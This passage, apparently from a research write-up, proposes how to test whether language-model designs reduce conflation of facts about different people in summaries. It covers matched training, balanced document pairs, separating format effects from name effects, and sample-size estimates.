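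To test whether any of these designs reduces conflation, researchers would need to count conflated statements in summaries from otherwise similar systems. They could build versions of one model with ordinary reading, document marks, a block mask, word-by-word combination and external records. They would need to train every version on the same summaries, because training alone accounted for much of the improvement in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and restored most of the lost accuracy in Ma and colleagues'.

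The documents would have to include cases where combining facts is right as well as cases where it is wrong. Otherwise a system could get a perfect score by never combining facts.

| Document pair | Correct treatment |
|---|---|
| Same name, with details that show two people | Keep their facts apart |
| The same documents, with one person renamed | Keep their facts apart |
| Same name, with details that show one person | Combine the facts |
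| Same name, with too little detail to decide | Keep the reports apart and state the uncertainty |

Experiments should vary document format separately from names. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), records about other entities in the same format as the correct record reduced accuracy more than records about entities with the same surname. If a test used only namesakes in similar reports, researchers could mistake an effect of the format for an effect of the name.

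Human readers would check each summary for facts attached to the wrong person or event, and for correct connections and important facts that it left out. If 10% of summaries from ordinary reading contained a conflation, compared with 5% from another design, the researchers would need about 430 summaries from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Using the same documents for every design could reduce that number.

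They should also run each version a second time with every person correctly identified. If conflation almost disappeared, the main problem would be deciding who is who. If it persisted, the model would be mixing up facts about people it had the information to tell apart.
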